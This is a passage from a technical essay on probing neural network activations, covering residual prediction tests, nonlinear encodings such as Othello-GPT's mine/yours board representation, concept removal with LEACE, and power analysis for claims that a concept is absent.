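E[rh]² / E[h²] ≤ E[g²],

with equality when h is proportional to g. The best function to test is thus the best prediction of the residual. Bradley and McClelland built a test on this argument. They estimate g by kernel regression, which predicts the residual at a point by averaging the residuals of nearby points, and then test whether the estimate correlates with the residual. In their simulations, this test rejected a false model more often than Bierens's did at every sample size. The estimate of g also indicates what the model has missed.

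Shah and Bühlmann (2015), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, extended the idea to any learner and called the method residual prediction tests. They fit a linear model, train the learner on its residuals and record how well it predicts them. For comparison, they fit the same linear model to simulated Gaussian noise and train the learner on those residuals. For ordinary least squares, the distribution of the scaled residuals does not depend on the unknown weights or the noise level, so the comparison is exact if the noise is Gaussian.

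They also show that the choice of learner can change the result. In a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with 10 measurements each, they tested whether squares and products of the measurements help predict disease progression. An unpenalised regression on all these terms, which is equivalent to the classical F-test, gave a p-value of about 10%. The lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero, gave one below 1%. They ran the lasso at 100 penalty strengths and took the most extreme result, then did the same for each simulated dataset so that choosing among 100 results would not make the p-value too small. A researcher who tries several learners on a probe's residuals can make the same correction by running all of them on every shuffled dataset and recording the best result from each dataset.

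A linear model with at least as many independent variables as examples leaves no training residual to test, so Shah and Bühlmann test whether a linear model with few variables is adequate. Probing researchers can avoid assuming that few variables are enough by testing held-out residuals. *A Two-Step Projection-Based Goodness-of-Fit Test for Ultra-High Dimensional Sparse Regressions* (2024) credits Shah and Bühlmann with the first goodness-of-fit test for more variables than observations, and says the problem had not yet been studied systematically.

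*Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (Huang, 2026) applies residual prediction to representation learning, in networks that forecast their own future internal states. If older observations help predict the forecast's errors, the current state may have lost relevant information, or the forecasting formula may be wrong. Huang treats these as separate possibilities, much as the two residual checks distinguish an absent concept from a badly fitted probe.

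### Choosing the functions

No learner is best for every pattern.

| Functions | Find easily | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Squares and products | Curves, rings and interactions | Cubic and periodic patterns |
| Kernel averages | Any smooth pattern in a few dimensions | Most patterns in thousands of dimensions |
| Random hidden units | Thresholds and bends along many directions | Patterns along directions far from every unit |
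| Boosted trees | Thresholds in single coordinates | Patterns along directions that mix many coordinates |
| Small neural networks | Patterns along directions they can learn | Weak patterns when examples are few |

Squares and pairwise products of the coordinates are the easiest nonlinear functions to interpret, but there are too many to use them all. With d coordinates there are d(d + 1)/2, or 8,390,656 when d is 4,096. The usual remedy is to keep only the leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Twelve components give 78 squares and products.

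Keeping more components can quickly inflate the fit's error on new data. Suppose a researcher has 1,600 held-out examples and trains on 1,280 of them in each fold. By the earlier formula for an unpenalised fit, 78 terms multiply the error on new data by about 1/(1 − 78/1,280), or 1.065, so the fit can predict new residuals better than a constant only if the quadratic terms explain more than about 6% of the residuals' variance. Fifty components yield 1,275 terms, just five fewer than the number of training examples, and the factor rises to about 256. A ridge penalty makes it possible to use more terms, but it also shrinks the signal.

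Reducing the dimension discards any pattern in the directions left out. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, but a network may encode a concept in directions that vary little. Partial least squares would choose directions almost at random, because after a successful linear check the residual has almost no covariance with any direction. A researcher can repeat the check with different numbers of components, but a negative result still applies only to the components included.

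Castle and Hendry reduce the number of functions in another way. They standardise all the principal components and use three functions of each one: its square z², its cube z³, and z·exp(−|z|), which captures patterns that flatten out. For 30 variables this gives 90 functions, whereas using all squares, cubes and products up to third order would give 5,425. The test omits products of different components, and in their simulations it had little power when the outcome depended on the product of two uncorrelated variables.

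Kernel methods don't need a list of terms, but they do need nearby examples. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance between two independent standard Gaussian vectors averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of only 181. Every such example is about equally far from every other, so averaging the residuals of nearby examples gives a result close to the average over all of them. Real activations concentrate much of their variance in fewer directions, which makes the problem less severe.

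Lee and colleagues' own test checks whether the outputs of random hidden units correlate with the residual. Each unit computes a random weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through an S-shaped curve. They tried the test on a series in which each value depended only on the sign of the previous one, plus noise. It detected the nonlinearity in 99% of samples of 200 observations, whereas a test based on squares detected it in only 15%. Squaring a value discards its sign, so squares are poorly suited to detecting a dependence on sign.

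However, the result depends on the random weights. For the US unemployment rate, five draws of the weights gave p-values from 0.07 to 0.975. Lee and colleagues recommend combining several draws with a correction for multiple tests. *Testing for Neglected Nonlinearity Using Regularized Artificial Neural Networks* (Lee, Xi and Zhang, 2013) later recommended using many more units, with a penalty or another way to reduce their number.

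Boosted trees split on one coordinate at a time, which suits a table of medical measurements better than a network's activations. For example, the target might be the squared projection onto a direction that weights 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates equally. The square of any single coordinate would then have a correlation of only 1/4,096 with the target. Rotating the activations to their principal components can help if the pattern lies along a few of them.

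A small neural network can learn the direction for itself, but it can also fail to train, for the same reasons as the undertrained linear probes described earlier. Before trusting a negative result, the researcher should add an artificial nonlinear signal of known size to the residuals and confirm that the network finds it.

### Reading the shape of an encoding

A quadratic fit can do more than detect a nonlinear encoding. Let z be the vector of the k principal components that the researcher kept, scaled so that each has variance 1. The fitted prediction of the residual is

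zᵀBz + constant,

where B is a symmetric k-by-k matrix. Its diagonal holds the coefficients of the squares, and each entry off the diagonal is half the coefficient of a product. Castle and Hendry use the same kind of expression to work out which patterns their test can detect.

Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the products disappear. If y₁, …, y_k are the coordinates along these directions and λ₁, …, λ_k are the corresponding eigenvalues, then

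zᵀBz = λ₁y₁² + λ₂y₂² + … + λ_k·y_k².

If the activations are Gaussian, the variance of this prediction is 2(λ₁² + … + λ_k²), so direction i contributes 2λᵢ². The eigenvalues therefore show how many directions the encoding uses and how they combine. In the examples below, the residual has variance 1 and the quadratic fit explains all of it.

| Nonzero eigenvalues | Residual | Shape |
|---|---|---|
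| 0.71 | (y₁² − 1)/√2 | Both ends of a line differ from the middle |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (y₁² + y₂² − 2)/2 | A ring differs from its centre |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | (y₁² − y₂²)/2 | A saddle, in which two directions interact |

The saddle is a product of two features, written in rotated coordinates. If y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, then (y₁² − y₂²)/2 = z₁z₂. The XOR in the earlier example had this form. If many eigenvalues have the same sign and a similar size, the residual depends on how far the whole activation vector is from its average.

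The eigenvalues depend on how the activations are scaled. Dividing a coordinate by ten multiplies the coefficient of its square by 100, so in the original units a large eigenvalue might only mean that a coordinate has small values. Rescaling doesn't change the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, but it is hard to tell from a finite sample which eigenvalues are really zero.

Even pure noise produces nonzero eigenvalues. With 12 components, 1,600 examples and a noise residual of variance 1, the largest would typically be around 0.08, with eigenvalues of both signs. A weak saddle is therefore the expected result of chance alone. Repeating the fit on shuffled residuals shows how large the eigenvalues have to be to stand out from noise.

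Different functions can have the same eigenvalues. For example, a residual that jumps when y₁ passes 1 or −1 gives one large eigenvalue, much as a smooth curve does. To tell them apart, the researcher can find the eigenvectors on one part of the data and plot the residual against y₁ on another. y₁ is a useful axis for this plot, which the failed probe's own predictions could not provide.

A quadratic fit cannot detect some nonlinear patterns. If a is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then a³ − 3a is uncorrelated with both a and a². If the activations lie evenly around a circle and the target is the cosine of three times the angle, the target is uncorrelated with every linear or quadratic function of the two coordinates. In Castle and Hendry's simulations, the test based on squares and products had very low power against a cubic term.

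### Did the learner compute the concept itself?

Suppose a network encodes two features, A and B, in separate directions and never combines them. A linear probe for their XOR fails, and a quadratic learner predicts the residual perfectly. By the definition used here, the XOR has a nonlinear encoding, because the activations determine it. But the learner multiplied A and B, and the network may not use their XOR. Similarly, a sufficiently flexible learner could recognise objects from an image's raw pixels.

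Gemma-2-2B answered only 60% of Billa's geography prompts correctly, yet the trained neural network gave the right country every time. The model's activations may contain correct answers that its output layer fails to use. But it is hard to rule out that the neural network learned which cities belong to which countries from its roughly 450 training prompts.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a safeguard in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can predict the labels only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When they probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech and grammatical relations,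 they found that popular neural-network probes had low selectivity. Dropout did little to raise it, but other ways of limiting the probes were effective.

A control task can test whether the learner could succeed by memorising something that recurs in the data, such as people's names. It gives each name a random number and uses that number in place of the residual in every example with that name. Shuffling the residuals can't test this, because the same name then gets different residuals in different examples, which leaves nothing to memorise. If the learner predicts the random numbers as well as it predicts the real residuals, memorised names could explain its success. Keeping all examples of a name in the same fold prevents the learner from using memorised names on held-out examples.

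Control tasks do not resolve the objection about XOR, because a learner can multiply two features without memorising any inputs. A closer comparison would be the XOR of two other features that the network encodes equally well but whose XOR would not help with its task. If the learner predicts both XORs equally well, we can conclude from its success on A XOR B only that the network encodes A and B.

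Tiago Pimentel and colleagues took the opposite view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They define probing as estimating how much information the activations contain about a property. Any probe gives a lower bound, and a better probe gives a tighter one, so they argue that researchers should use the best probe available, however complex. They also point out that activations cannot contain more information about a property than the input does. If we can reconstruct the sentence from a network's activations, the activations contain as much information about the property as the sentence does, and measuring that information does not show what the network has learned.

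The two positions suit different claims. A researcher who argues that a concept is absent needs the most powerful learner available. If the claim is instead that the network has computed the concept and stores it in a nonlinear form, the researcher needs evidence that the learner did little of that computation.

Restricting the learner can provide such evidence. A quadratic learner can multiply features only in pairs. If A, B and C are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, the product ABC is uncorrelated with every square and pairwise product of the three. A quadratic learner can therefore predict ABC only if the network has already done part of the multiplication. Limiting the training data works similarly. If a small learner can predict the residual after training on only a few hundred examples, it probably had little computation left to do.

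It also helps to repeat both checks on a network with the same architecture and random weights, because its activations may preserve much of the input even though it has learned nothing. Suppose a linear probe has an R² of 0.5 and a nonlinear one 0.8 in the trained network, compared with 0.1 and 0.8 in the random network. Training has then made the concept easier to read linearly, but the remaining gap of 0.3 isn't evidence that the network learned a nonlinear code, because the same kind of nonlinear probe does just as well on the random network. If the nonlinear probe had an R² of only 0.3 in the random network, training would have made the concept more accessible to that kind of probe. The comparison is fair only if each network gets its own well-fitted linear probe. Otherwise, differences in the scale of the activations can distort the result, as they did in Johny and Sankoorikal's seizure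 experiments.

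## Concepts that were present but not linear

One of the best-known nonlinear encodings comes from a network that predicts moves in Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of legal but otherwise random moves. The lists contained only the squares played, not the boards or rules, yet 99.99% of the model's predicted moves were legal. Li and colleagues then probed its 512 activations for whether each square was black, white or empty.

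Li and colleagues' linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares at every layer, while a small neural network misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. On a randomly weighted copy of the model, whose activations still preserve some of the moves, both kinds of probe misclassified at least 25%. They therefore concluded that training had produced a nonlinear representation of the board.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

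Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. With these labels, a linear probe was nearly perfect. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, got similar results with linear probes. The table gives the accuracies. For the two older studies, they are from the best layer.

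| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | about 89% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 99.6% | 99% |

Most of the linear probes' 75% or 80% accuracy comes from empty squares. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of the squares are empty. A probe that could tell empty squares from occupied ones but guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time. In Garg's data, always giving the most common answer is right 46% of the time, and if that answer is "empty", the same calculation gives 73%. The linear probes were therefore hardly detecting colour, and Garg found that knowing who placed each disc predicts the board better than they did.

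To see why, take a single square and define three variables. Let C be 1 if the square is black, −1 if it is white and 0 if it is empty. Let M be 1 if it is mine, −1 if it is yours and 0 if it is empty. Let S be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. On black's turns "mine" means black, and on white's turns it means white, so

C = S × M.

Suppose that one activation coordinate equals M plus unrelated noise. Its covariance with C is some positive number v on black's turns and −v on white's turns. The covariance over all turns is the weighted average of these two, plus a term that depends on how the means of the coordinate and C differ between black's and white's turns. If the players have equally many turns and M has the same distribution on both, the total covariance is zero. The best linear estimate of C then gives the coordinate no weight, however accurately it encodes M.

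In a real game the cancellation is only partial. When each player has equally many turns, the covariance of S with C is the average of M. If the player who has just moved tends to have more discs than the opponent, that average isn't zero, and a linear probe can do slightly better than chance by using whose turn it is.

The result also depends on the mix of positions in the dataset. Suppose the square always holds a disc, M is 1 or −1 with equal probability whoever's turn it is, and a fraction f of the positions are black's turns. The best linear weight on M is the average of S, which is 2f − 1, and

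R² = (2f − 1)².

R² is 0 when f is one half, 0.25 when f is three quarters, and 1 when f is 1, meaning that it is black's turn in every position. A researcher who probed only black's turns would have reported a perfect linear encoding of colour in the same network.

The residual checks would have detected this. A squared-loss probe for colour predicts little more than a constant, and its residual passes the linear check. If the activations carry both S and M, a quadratic learner then finds their product. The fitted quadratic has two large eigenvalues with opposite signs, which is the saddle described earlier. The sum and difference of their eigenvectors point along the turn and mine/yours directions, so the researcher can use the fit to find better labels.

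If you can guess the second variable, an easier test is to run the linear check separately for each of its values. If the residual correlates with the activations in both groups, but in opposite directions, the target is probably a product of that variable and something the network encodes linearly.

The original conclusion that colour has a nonlinear encoding in Othello-GPT holds under the definition used here, and Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. But the network itself seems to use mine/yours. Some of its attention heads, which move information between positions, attend only to every other move and so to one player's moves. Colour is not inherently nonlinear either. Since S² = 1, we can equally write M = S × C, so the linear probe for mine/yours would have failed in a network that stored colour directly.

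The new labels also reveal a weakness in the nonlinear probes. At every layer, the linear probe for mine/yours was more accurate than the nonlinear probe for black/white. After the first layer, their accuracies were 94.8% and 88.6% respectively. A piece's colour can be worked out from its mine/yours label and whose turn it is, so if the activations encode the turn, much of the nonlinear probe's 11.4% error there was due to the probe. Garg's nonlinear probe had a similar error of about 11%, and a researcher who relied on it would have greatly overestimated how much of the board state was missing from the activations.

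### A classifier built to defeat linear probes

In BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026), entrants received a small text classifier and had to find the one feature that it does not represent linearly at a certain layer. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, built the classifier for the puzzle. An existing language model turns a short text into 384 numbers, and five further layers use these to predict eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text mentions a food, mentions a country or is a question. The puzzle concerns the 64 activations after the second of these five layers.

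One solver's linear probes had an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the eight features but only 0.487 for country, which is no better than guessing. A small neural network using the same activations reached 0.987 for country.

The classifier computes its answers from these 64 activations alone and is right about country 96.4% of the time, so the concept cannot be absent from them. The *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* describes a nonlinear probe with a slightly higher accuracy of 97.3%. If we treat its answers as predictions of 0 or 1, each mistake has a squared error of 1, so the mean squared error is 0.027. About half the texts mention a country, so the label's variance is about 0.25. The absent share is therefore at most 0.027/0.25, or about 0.11.

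The rest must be nonlinear or unlearned. The two classes have nearly the same average activations, so a missed linear direction is unlikely. When the solver assigned each text to the class with the nearer average, it was right 49.5% of the time. If the averages were exactly equal, the LEACE theorem would rule out any useful linear probe. The nonlinear share is then at least 0.89, and the unlearned share is close to zero.

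The solver fitted a quadratic function of the first eight principal components to the country label to find the shape of the encoding. This is equivalent to predicting the residual, since the linear probe had explained nothing. The fit had an AUC of 0.973. One eigenvalue was more than three times as large as any other, which suggests that country is encoded along a line whose two ends differ from its middle. The direction of this line had a cosine of 0.87 with the linear probe for food. The squared projection onto the food direction alone predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. Texts that mention a country lie near zero on this axis, and the others lie further out on either side.

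Another solver described the encoding as an XOR with food, which seems to conflict with this account. The first solver had checked whether the country label matched the XOR, AND or OR of any two other labels, and the best match was 51.2%, about what chance would give. In fact both descriptions are right. Let F be 1 if the text mentions food and −1 if not, and let K be the same for country. In a simplified version, the four kinds of text have these positions z on the axis, where L is larger than s:

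| | Country | No country |
|---|---|---|
| Food | s | L |
| No food | −s | −L |

With c = (L + s)/2 and d = (L − s)/2, a single formula covers all four:

z = F(c − dK) = cF − dFK.

The position on the axis therefore combines food with FK, the XOR of food and country, although the country label is not itself an XOR of two other labels. Either of two operations recovers country:

- Multiplying by F gives Fz = c − dK.
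- Squaring gives z² = c² + d² − 2cdK.

Both results are linear in K. The second solver used the first operation, and a linear probe's accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.93.

The formula also explains why the linear probe failed. The average of zK is c times the average of FK, minus d times the average of F. Both averages are close to zero because the dataset contains almost equal numbers of the four kinds of text (368, 386, 381 and 365). As with the turns in Othello, a linear probe would work on the food texts alone, and the same probe with its sign reversed would work on the others.

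The *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* describes a plane in which the direction from the centre indicates food and sentiment, while the distance from the centre indicates country. A classifier that used only the direction was right about food 98.3% of the time and about sentiment 98.0%, but about country only 46.3%. The single axis is a projection of this plane onto a line, which places a disc at the centre of a ring in the middle of the line. This loses little accuracy, since the best one-dimensional projection gave 94.7%, compared with 97.3% for two dimensions.

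Principal components were a poor way to find the plane. The first two gave an AUC of only 0.86, and it took about twelve to reach 0.99, because the other seven features also contribute variance. The better projection came from a neural network that learned two weighted sums of the activations and predicted country from only those. A researcher who runs the nonlinear check on a few principal components should therefore also try a learned projection.

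Country was linearly readable just before this layer's last operation, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Of the 64 units, 53 had negative values for nearly every text, and a linear probe on just those 53 was right about country 98.1% of the time. The ReLU set those values to zero, and a linear probe on the remaining 11 units was right only 47.6% of the time. The distance code was already present before the ReLU, and only that code remained afterward.

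The next layer makes country linear again. Each of its most important units responds on one side of a line across the plane, and these sides face outwards in different directions, so the sum of the units' outputs grows with distance from the centre. A probe one step earlier or one layer later would have found a linear encoding, so probing neighbouring layers is worthwhile before concluding that a network stores a concept nonlinearly.

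### Days on a circle

Some concepts are naturally circular. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that language models such as GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around one circle in activation space and the months of the year around another. A linear probe can read some targets from a circle but not others.

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and give day k the angle θ = 2πk/7. Suppose that all days are equally common and that the activations are exactly cos θ and sin θ. A linear probe for either of these numbers is then perfect, because each is an activation coordinate. The day number is another matter. Its variance is 4, and its covariances with cos θ and sin θ are −0.5 and −1.04. Each coordinate has variance 0.5 and they are uncorrelated, so

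R² = (0.5²/0.5 + 1.04²/0.5)/4 ≈ 0.66.

The activations determine the day, so the missing third is entirely nonlinear. Most of the error occurs where the week wraps around. Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle, but their numbers differ by six, and the best linear estimate gives 4 for Sunday and 2 for Monday. The nonlinear check would detect this, because adding squares and products of the two coordinates raises R² to 0.87, and adding cubic terms raises it to 1.

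Other targets based on the same seven points give very different results.

| Target | R² of the best linear estimate |
|---|---|
| Cosine or sine of the angle | 1 |
| Day number | 0.66 |
| Weekend or not | 0.65 |
| One particular day or not | 0.33 |
| Monday, Wednesday or Friday, or not | 0.05 |

Even from these values, we can't tell whether a linear classifier would work. Saturday and Sunday are next to each other, so a threshold on a linear score can separate them from the other days without error. If we fit a separate linear score for each of the seven days, the correct day always has the highest score, although each score has an R² of only 0.33. A researcher who reported accuracy would therefore call the day linearly encoded, while one who regressed on the day number would report a substantial nonlinear part. No straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, so a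 linear probe for that group has a low R² and also misclassifies some days.

For periodic concepts such as months, hours or compass directions, it therefore makes sense to probe for the sine and cosine first. If both probes succeed, their outputs give the angle, which determines the day number.

These calculations assume that the activations encode the day only in the circle, which is doubtful at the word "Monday" itself. A language model's activations have thousands of coordinates, and a linear formula can assign any seven numbers to seven points in general position if there are at least six dimensions. A linear probe could then learn the correct day numbers perfectly, so interpreting its success would require a control task with randomly numbered days.

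### What survives linear removal

After a method such as LEACE removes a concept linearly, a linear probe can no longer find it, but a nonlinear learner may still recover much of it.

Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, measured this in networks that predict the properties of molecules. To separate information about how a molecule's atoms are arranged from information about its composition, Steier regressed each activation coordinate on six composition features (the proportions of five elements and the number of atoms) and subtracted the fitted values. Steier then tested the edit by predicting average atomic mass from the edited activations of 2,000 molecules. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element proportions, so the edit should have removed all linear information about it.

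| Network | Ridge R² | Boosted trees R² |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, pretrained | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| ANI-2x | −0.002 | 0.93 |
| ViSNet | −0.003 | 0.89 |
| SchNet | −0.003 | 0.85 |
| MACE, trained on small molecules only | −0.003 | 0.71 |
| DimeNet++ | −0.003 | 0.68 |

Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends using only linear probes on edited activations. That makes sense for the original purpose, because if trees predicted a property that depends on both arrangement and composition, part of their score could come from leftover composition. But the scores are cross-validated, so the trees did find real information about composition. The ridge score can't show whether the edit removed composition, because the edit forces that score to be about zero.

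A small example shows how so much can survive the edit. Let the concept Z be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the two activations be Z² and Z³. Z² has zero covariance with Z, so the edit doesn't change it. Z³ has a covariance of 3 with Z, so the edit changes it to Z³ − 3Z = Z(Z² − 3). Both edited activations are now uncorrelated with Z, but a nonlinear learner can still recover Z exactly by subtracting 3 from the first and dividing the second by the result.

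The edit can add information about Z. Suppose the only activation is 1 when Z is positive and −1 when it is negative. The regression weight on Z is about 0.8, so the edited activation is the sign of Z minus 0.8Z. The original activation is 1 whether Z is 0.1 or 3, but the edited activation is −1.4 only when Z is 3. Steier's edit also subtracts the composition features, so the trees may have recovered some information about composition that the edit had added.

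The standard form of LEACE avoids this problem because it computes the edited activations from the original ones alone, so it cannot add information. Training boosted trees on the activations before and after this edit would show how much of the concept the network had encoded in a form that linear removal does not erase.

The same caution applies to removing a concept from a single score. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, studied scores meant to measure text quality that partly reflect surface features such as length. They subtracted the part of each score that a ridge regression predicted from those features. They count the result as decorrelated if its correlation with one surface index is at most 0.05, and they state that this criterion does not constrain nonlinear uses of the score.

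### How often real models show a nonlinear gap

Audio models provide the clearest case of almost no gap between linear and nonlinear probes. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) probed four audio models for speaking style, using recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven ways, such as happily, sadly or in a whisper. They trained the probes on three speakers and tested them on a fourth. At 19 layers, they compared logistic regression with a small neural network. The neural network's accuracy was 1.0 percentage point lower on average, ranging from 4.1 points lower to 0.4 points higher.

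Koduru and colleagues conclude that their linear probes decode nearly as much as any probe could. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because a neural network trained on the target instead of the residual can lose accuracy on the linear part. A loss of 3 points there could hide a nonlinear gain of 2. Still, a gap as large as the one for black and white discs in Othello would almost certainly have been visible.

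*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) is a broader study of six language models on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter. For each of the 72 model-task pairs, Nadaf tested whether the correct answers were readable from the activations at any layer before the model answered. They counted as readable if the correct answer was among a method's ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of the examples.

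| Simplest method that could read the answer | Combinations |
|---|---|
| The model's own output layer, applied directly (the logit lens) | 61 |
| The same after rescaling and shifting each coordinate | 1 |
| A small neural network | 5 |
| None of these | 5 |

Only the neural network could read five of the answers, and Nadaf describes these as nonlinearly encoded. The most striking is the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, where the logit lens succeeded for 8% of the examples and the neural network for 91%. Memorisation does not explain this, because the same network trained on shuffled answers reached only 35%. Memorisation could, however, explain the results for the colours of objects. The neural networks succeeded for 82% to 88% of those examples, but so few colours occur that networks trained on shuffled answers did at least as well.

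However, neither of the simpler methods is a fitted linear probe, so they may have missed linear information, as in Billa's experiments. An answer that passed the 10% threshold with the logit lens could still have a large nonlinear part. The five combinations therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on how many of the 72 encodings are nonlinear.

Most reported gaps have the same weakness. The table lists some gaps from networks that nobody designed to hide a concept, including two from earlier sections.

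| Network and target | Linear | Nonlinear | Could a better linear probe close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, black or white (accuracy) | 75.0% | 98.7% | Unlikely, since C = S × M cancels most of the covariance |
| GPT-OSS-20B, whether it will answer correctly (AUC) | 0.64 | 0.76 | Possibly |
| Qwen3 embedding model, grade of an essay (kappa) | 0.672 | 0.720 | Possibly |
| Gemma-2-9B, first letter (top-ten accuracy) | 8% | 91% | Quite possibly, since the linear method was the logit lens |
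| Qwen2.5-Omni, speaking style at the best layer (accuracy) | 85.3% | 84.8% | No gap |

These cases don't show how often concepts are present but not linear, because researchers chose the targets for other reasons and a surprising gap between linear and nonlinear probes is more likely to be published than a tie. Only the Othello gap has a known cause, and there the encoding was linear under different labels. One case doesn't establish a rule, but it is a good reason to try other labels before building a more powerful probe.

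A tie between linear and nonlinear probes can also be misleading when both scores are low. In Chroma-4B, one of the audio models, probe accuracy for speaking style is about 85% late in the audio encoder. At the entry to the next component Koduru and colleagues probed, accuracy falls to 57% for the linear probe and 56% for the neural network. Twelve layers later, the linear probe's accuracy is back up to 80%. Later layers can only use what reaches them, so the information must have come from another input or been present at the entry in a form that neither probe could detect. The probes received an average over all audio positions, which may have obscured the information.

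## When nothing predicts the residual: concluding that a concept is absent

Suppose that a probe's R² is close to zero, its held-out residual passes the linear check, and none of the nonlinear learners tried predicts the residual better than chance. We can then conclude that these learners found no signal with this many examples, and that they would probably have found one above some stated size. This is a narrower claim than that the network does not represent the concept. The size matters because a check on ten examples would nearly always find no signal too.

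*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that pool information through a market, includes a null result that is almost uninformative. The paper calculates each test's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the test would find 80% of the time. For one test of strategic prompting, this was 0.38, but the baseline error was only 0.28, so the test could easily have missed a prompt that removed the error completely.

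### How large a signal could go unnoticed

The calculation is simplest when the researcher knows in advance which function of the activations to test. Over n examples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a correlation above 1.64/√n. This test detects a true correlation of 2.49/√n about 80% of the time. Squaring that correlation gives a minimum detectable R² of about 6.2/n, or 0.4% with 1,600 examples.

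A learner that has to find the function for itself is much less sensitive. Suppose that the activations have d uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and that the signal is linear but could point in any direction. With a strong ridge penalty and five-fold cross-fitting, the minimum detectable R² is roughly

4√d / n.

With 4,096 coordinates and 1,600 examples, the limit is 16%, about forty times the limit for a known function. A linear check that finds nothing in that much data could therefore have missed a linear formula that explains 10% of the residual's variance. Ten times as many examples would lower the limit to 1.6%.

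Real activations have correlated coordinates, and there is no comparable formula for a neural network learner. In practice, one can instead plant a signal of known size and count how often the check detects it. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) similarly uses simulation to judge whether a dataset is large enough to tell two probes apart, with 80% power as the usual target.

### Planting a signal in the activations

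For a linear signal, the procedure has four steps:

1. Shuffle the residuals among the examples, which breaks any real relation with the activations.
2. Pick a direction u of length 1 and add κ·r·u to each example's activations, where r is its shuffled residual scaled to variance 1.
3. Run the whole check on the altered data, including any standardisation, reduction to principal components and choice of penalty.
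4. Repeat this a few hundred times at each of several values of κ, and record how often the check detects the signal.

The formula for the linear MMSE estimator converts κ into an R². Planting the signal changes the covariance matrix from Σ to Σ + κ²uuᵀ and the cross-covariance from zero to κu, so

R² = κ²v / (1 + κ²v), where v = uᵀΣ⁻¹u.

If every direction has variance 1, then v is 1 and κ = 0.5 plants a signal with an R² of 0.2. But if half of the principal directions have variance 1 and the other half have variance 0.01, v is about 50 for a typical random u, and 99% of it comes from the low-variance half. A learner that keeps only the leading principal components would miss nearly all of this signal, so it is worth planting signals along high-variance and low-variance directions separately.

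To plant a nonlinear signal, we can give each example a random sign S, then add κS along one direction and κS·r along another. Neither addition covaries with the residual, because S averages to zero, but their product is proportional to r. The linear check should therefore miss this signal and the nonlinear check should find it. A fit that is given the two directions measures the size of the planted signal.

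The results yield two numbers to report: the minimum detectable R², and an upper bound on what the real check missed. The upper bound is the planted R² at which 95% of the runs score higher than the real data did. Both numbers are shares of the residual's variance, and multiplying them by (1 − the original probe's R²) converts them into shares of the target's variance. A finding of absence might read: "Ridge regression and a small neural network found nothing in 1,600 held-out examples. Four times out of five, they would have found a planted linear signal that explained 16% of the variance."

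*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) tests whether signals about a network's internal routing add information about uncertainty beyond the network's outputs. It reports a complete power curve for one image classifier, using synthetic signals whose size is the reduction in log loss, in nats. The study ran the test on 5,000 examples, 200 times at each size.

| Planted gain (nats) | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
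|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detections in 200 runs | 4 | 14 | 32 | 86 | 191 | 200 |

Interpolating the power curve gives 80% power at a gain of about 0.004 nats, which would correspond to an R² of 0.8% for a Gaussian target. In the study, none of the 22 combinations of mechanism, model and dataset passed the full screen, and the paper states that this does not establish absence. The screen required several criteria to hold at once, so its power was probably lower than that shown by the curve.

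Other tests are far less sensitive. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) tests whether descriptors of a network's training checkpoints predict something that conventional measurements miss. The test reliably detected a planted signal only when the signal's standard deviation equalled that of the descriptor's own residual, which made the signal about half of the total variance. The real signal was 7.7 times smaller than this threshold, so the paper leaves open whether weaker signals exist. It also limits the calibration to the kind of signal planted, which was linear.

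Positive controls can fail too. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), the positive control was a direction whose removal should damage a language model's prediction of a concept's word. The test detected this direction for all 110 features at layer 8 of Pythia-160m, but for only 7% of 99 features at layer 8 of the larger Pythia-410m. The low rate doesn't measure the test's power, because for 93% of those 99 features, removing the direction damaged predictions of the concept less than predictions elsewhere.

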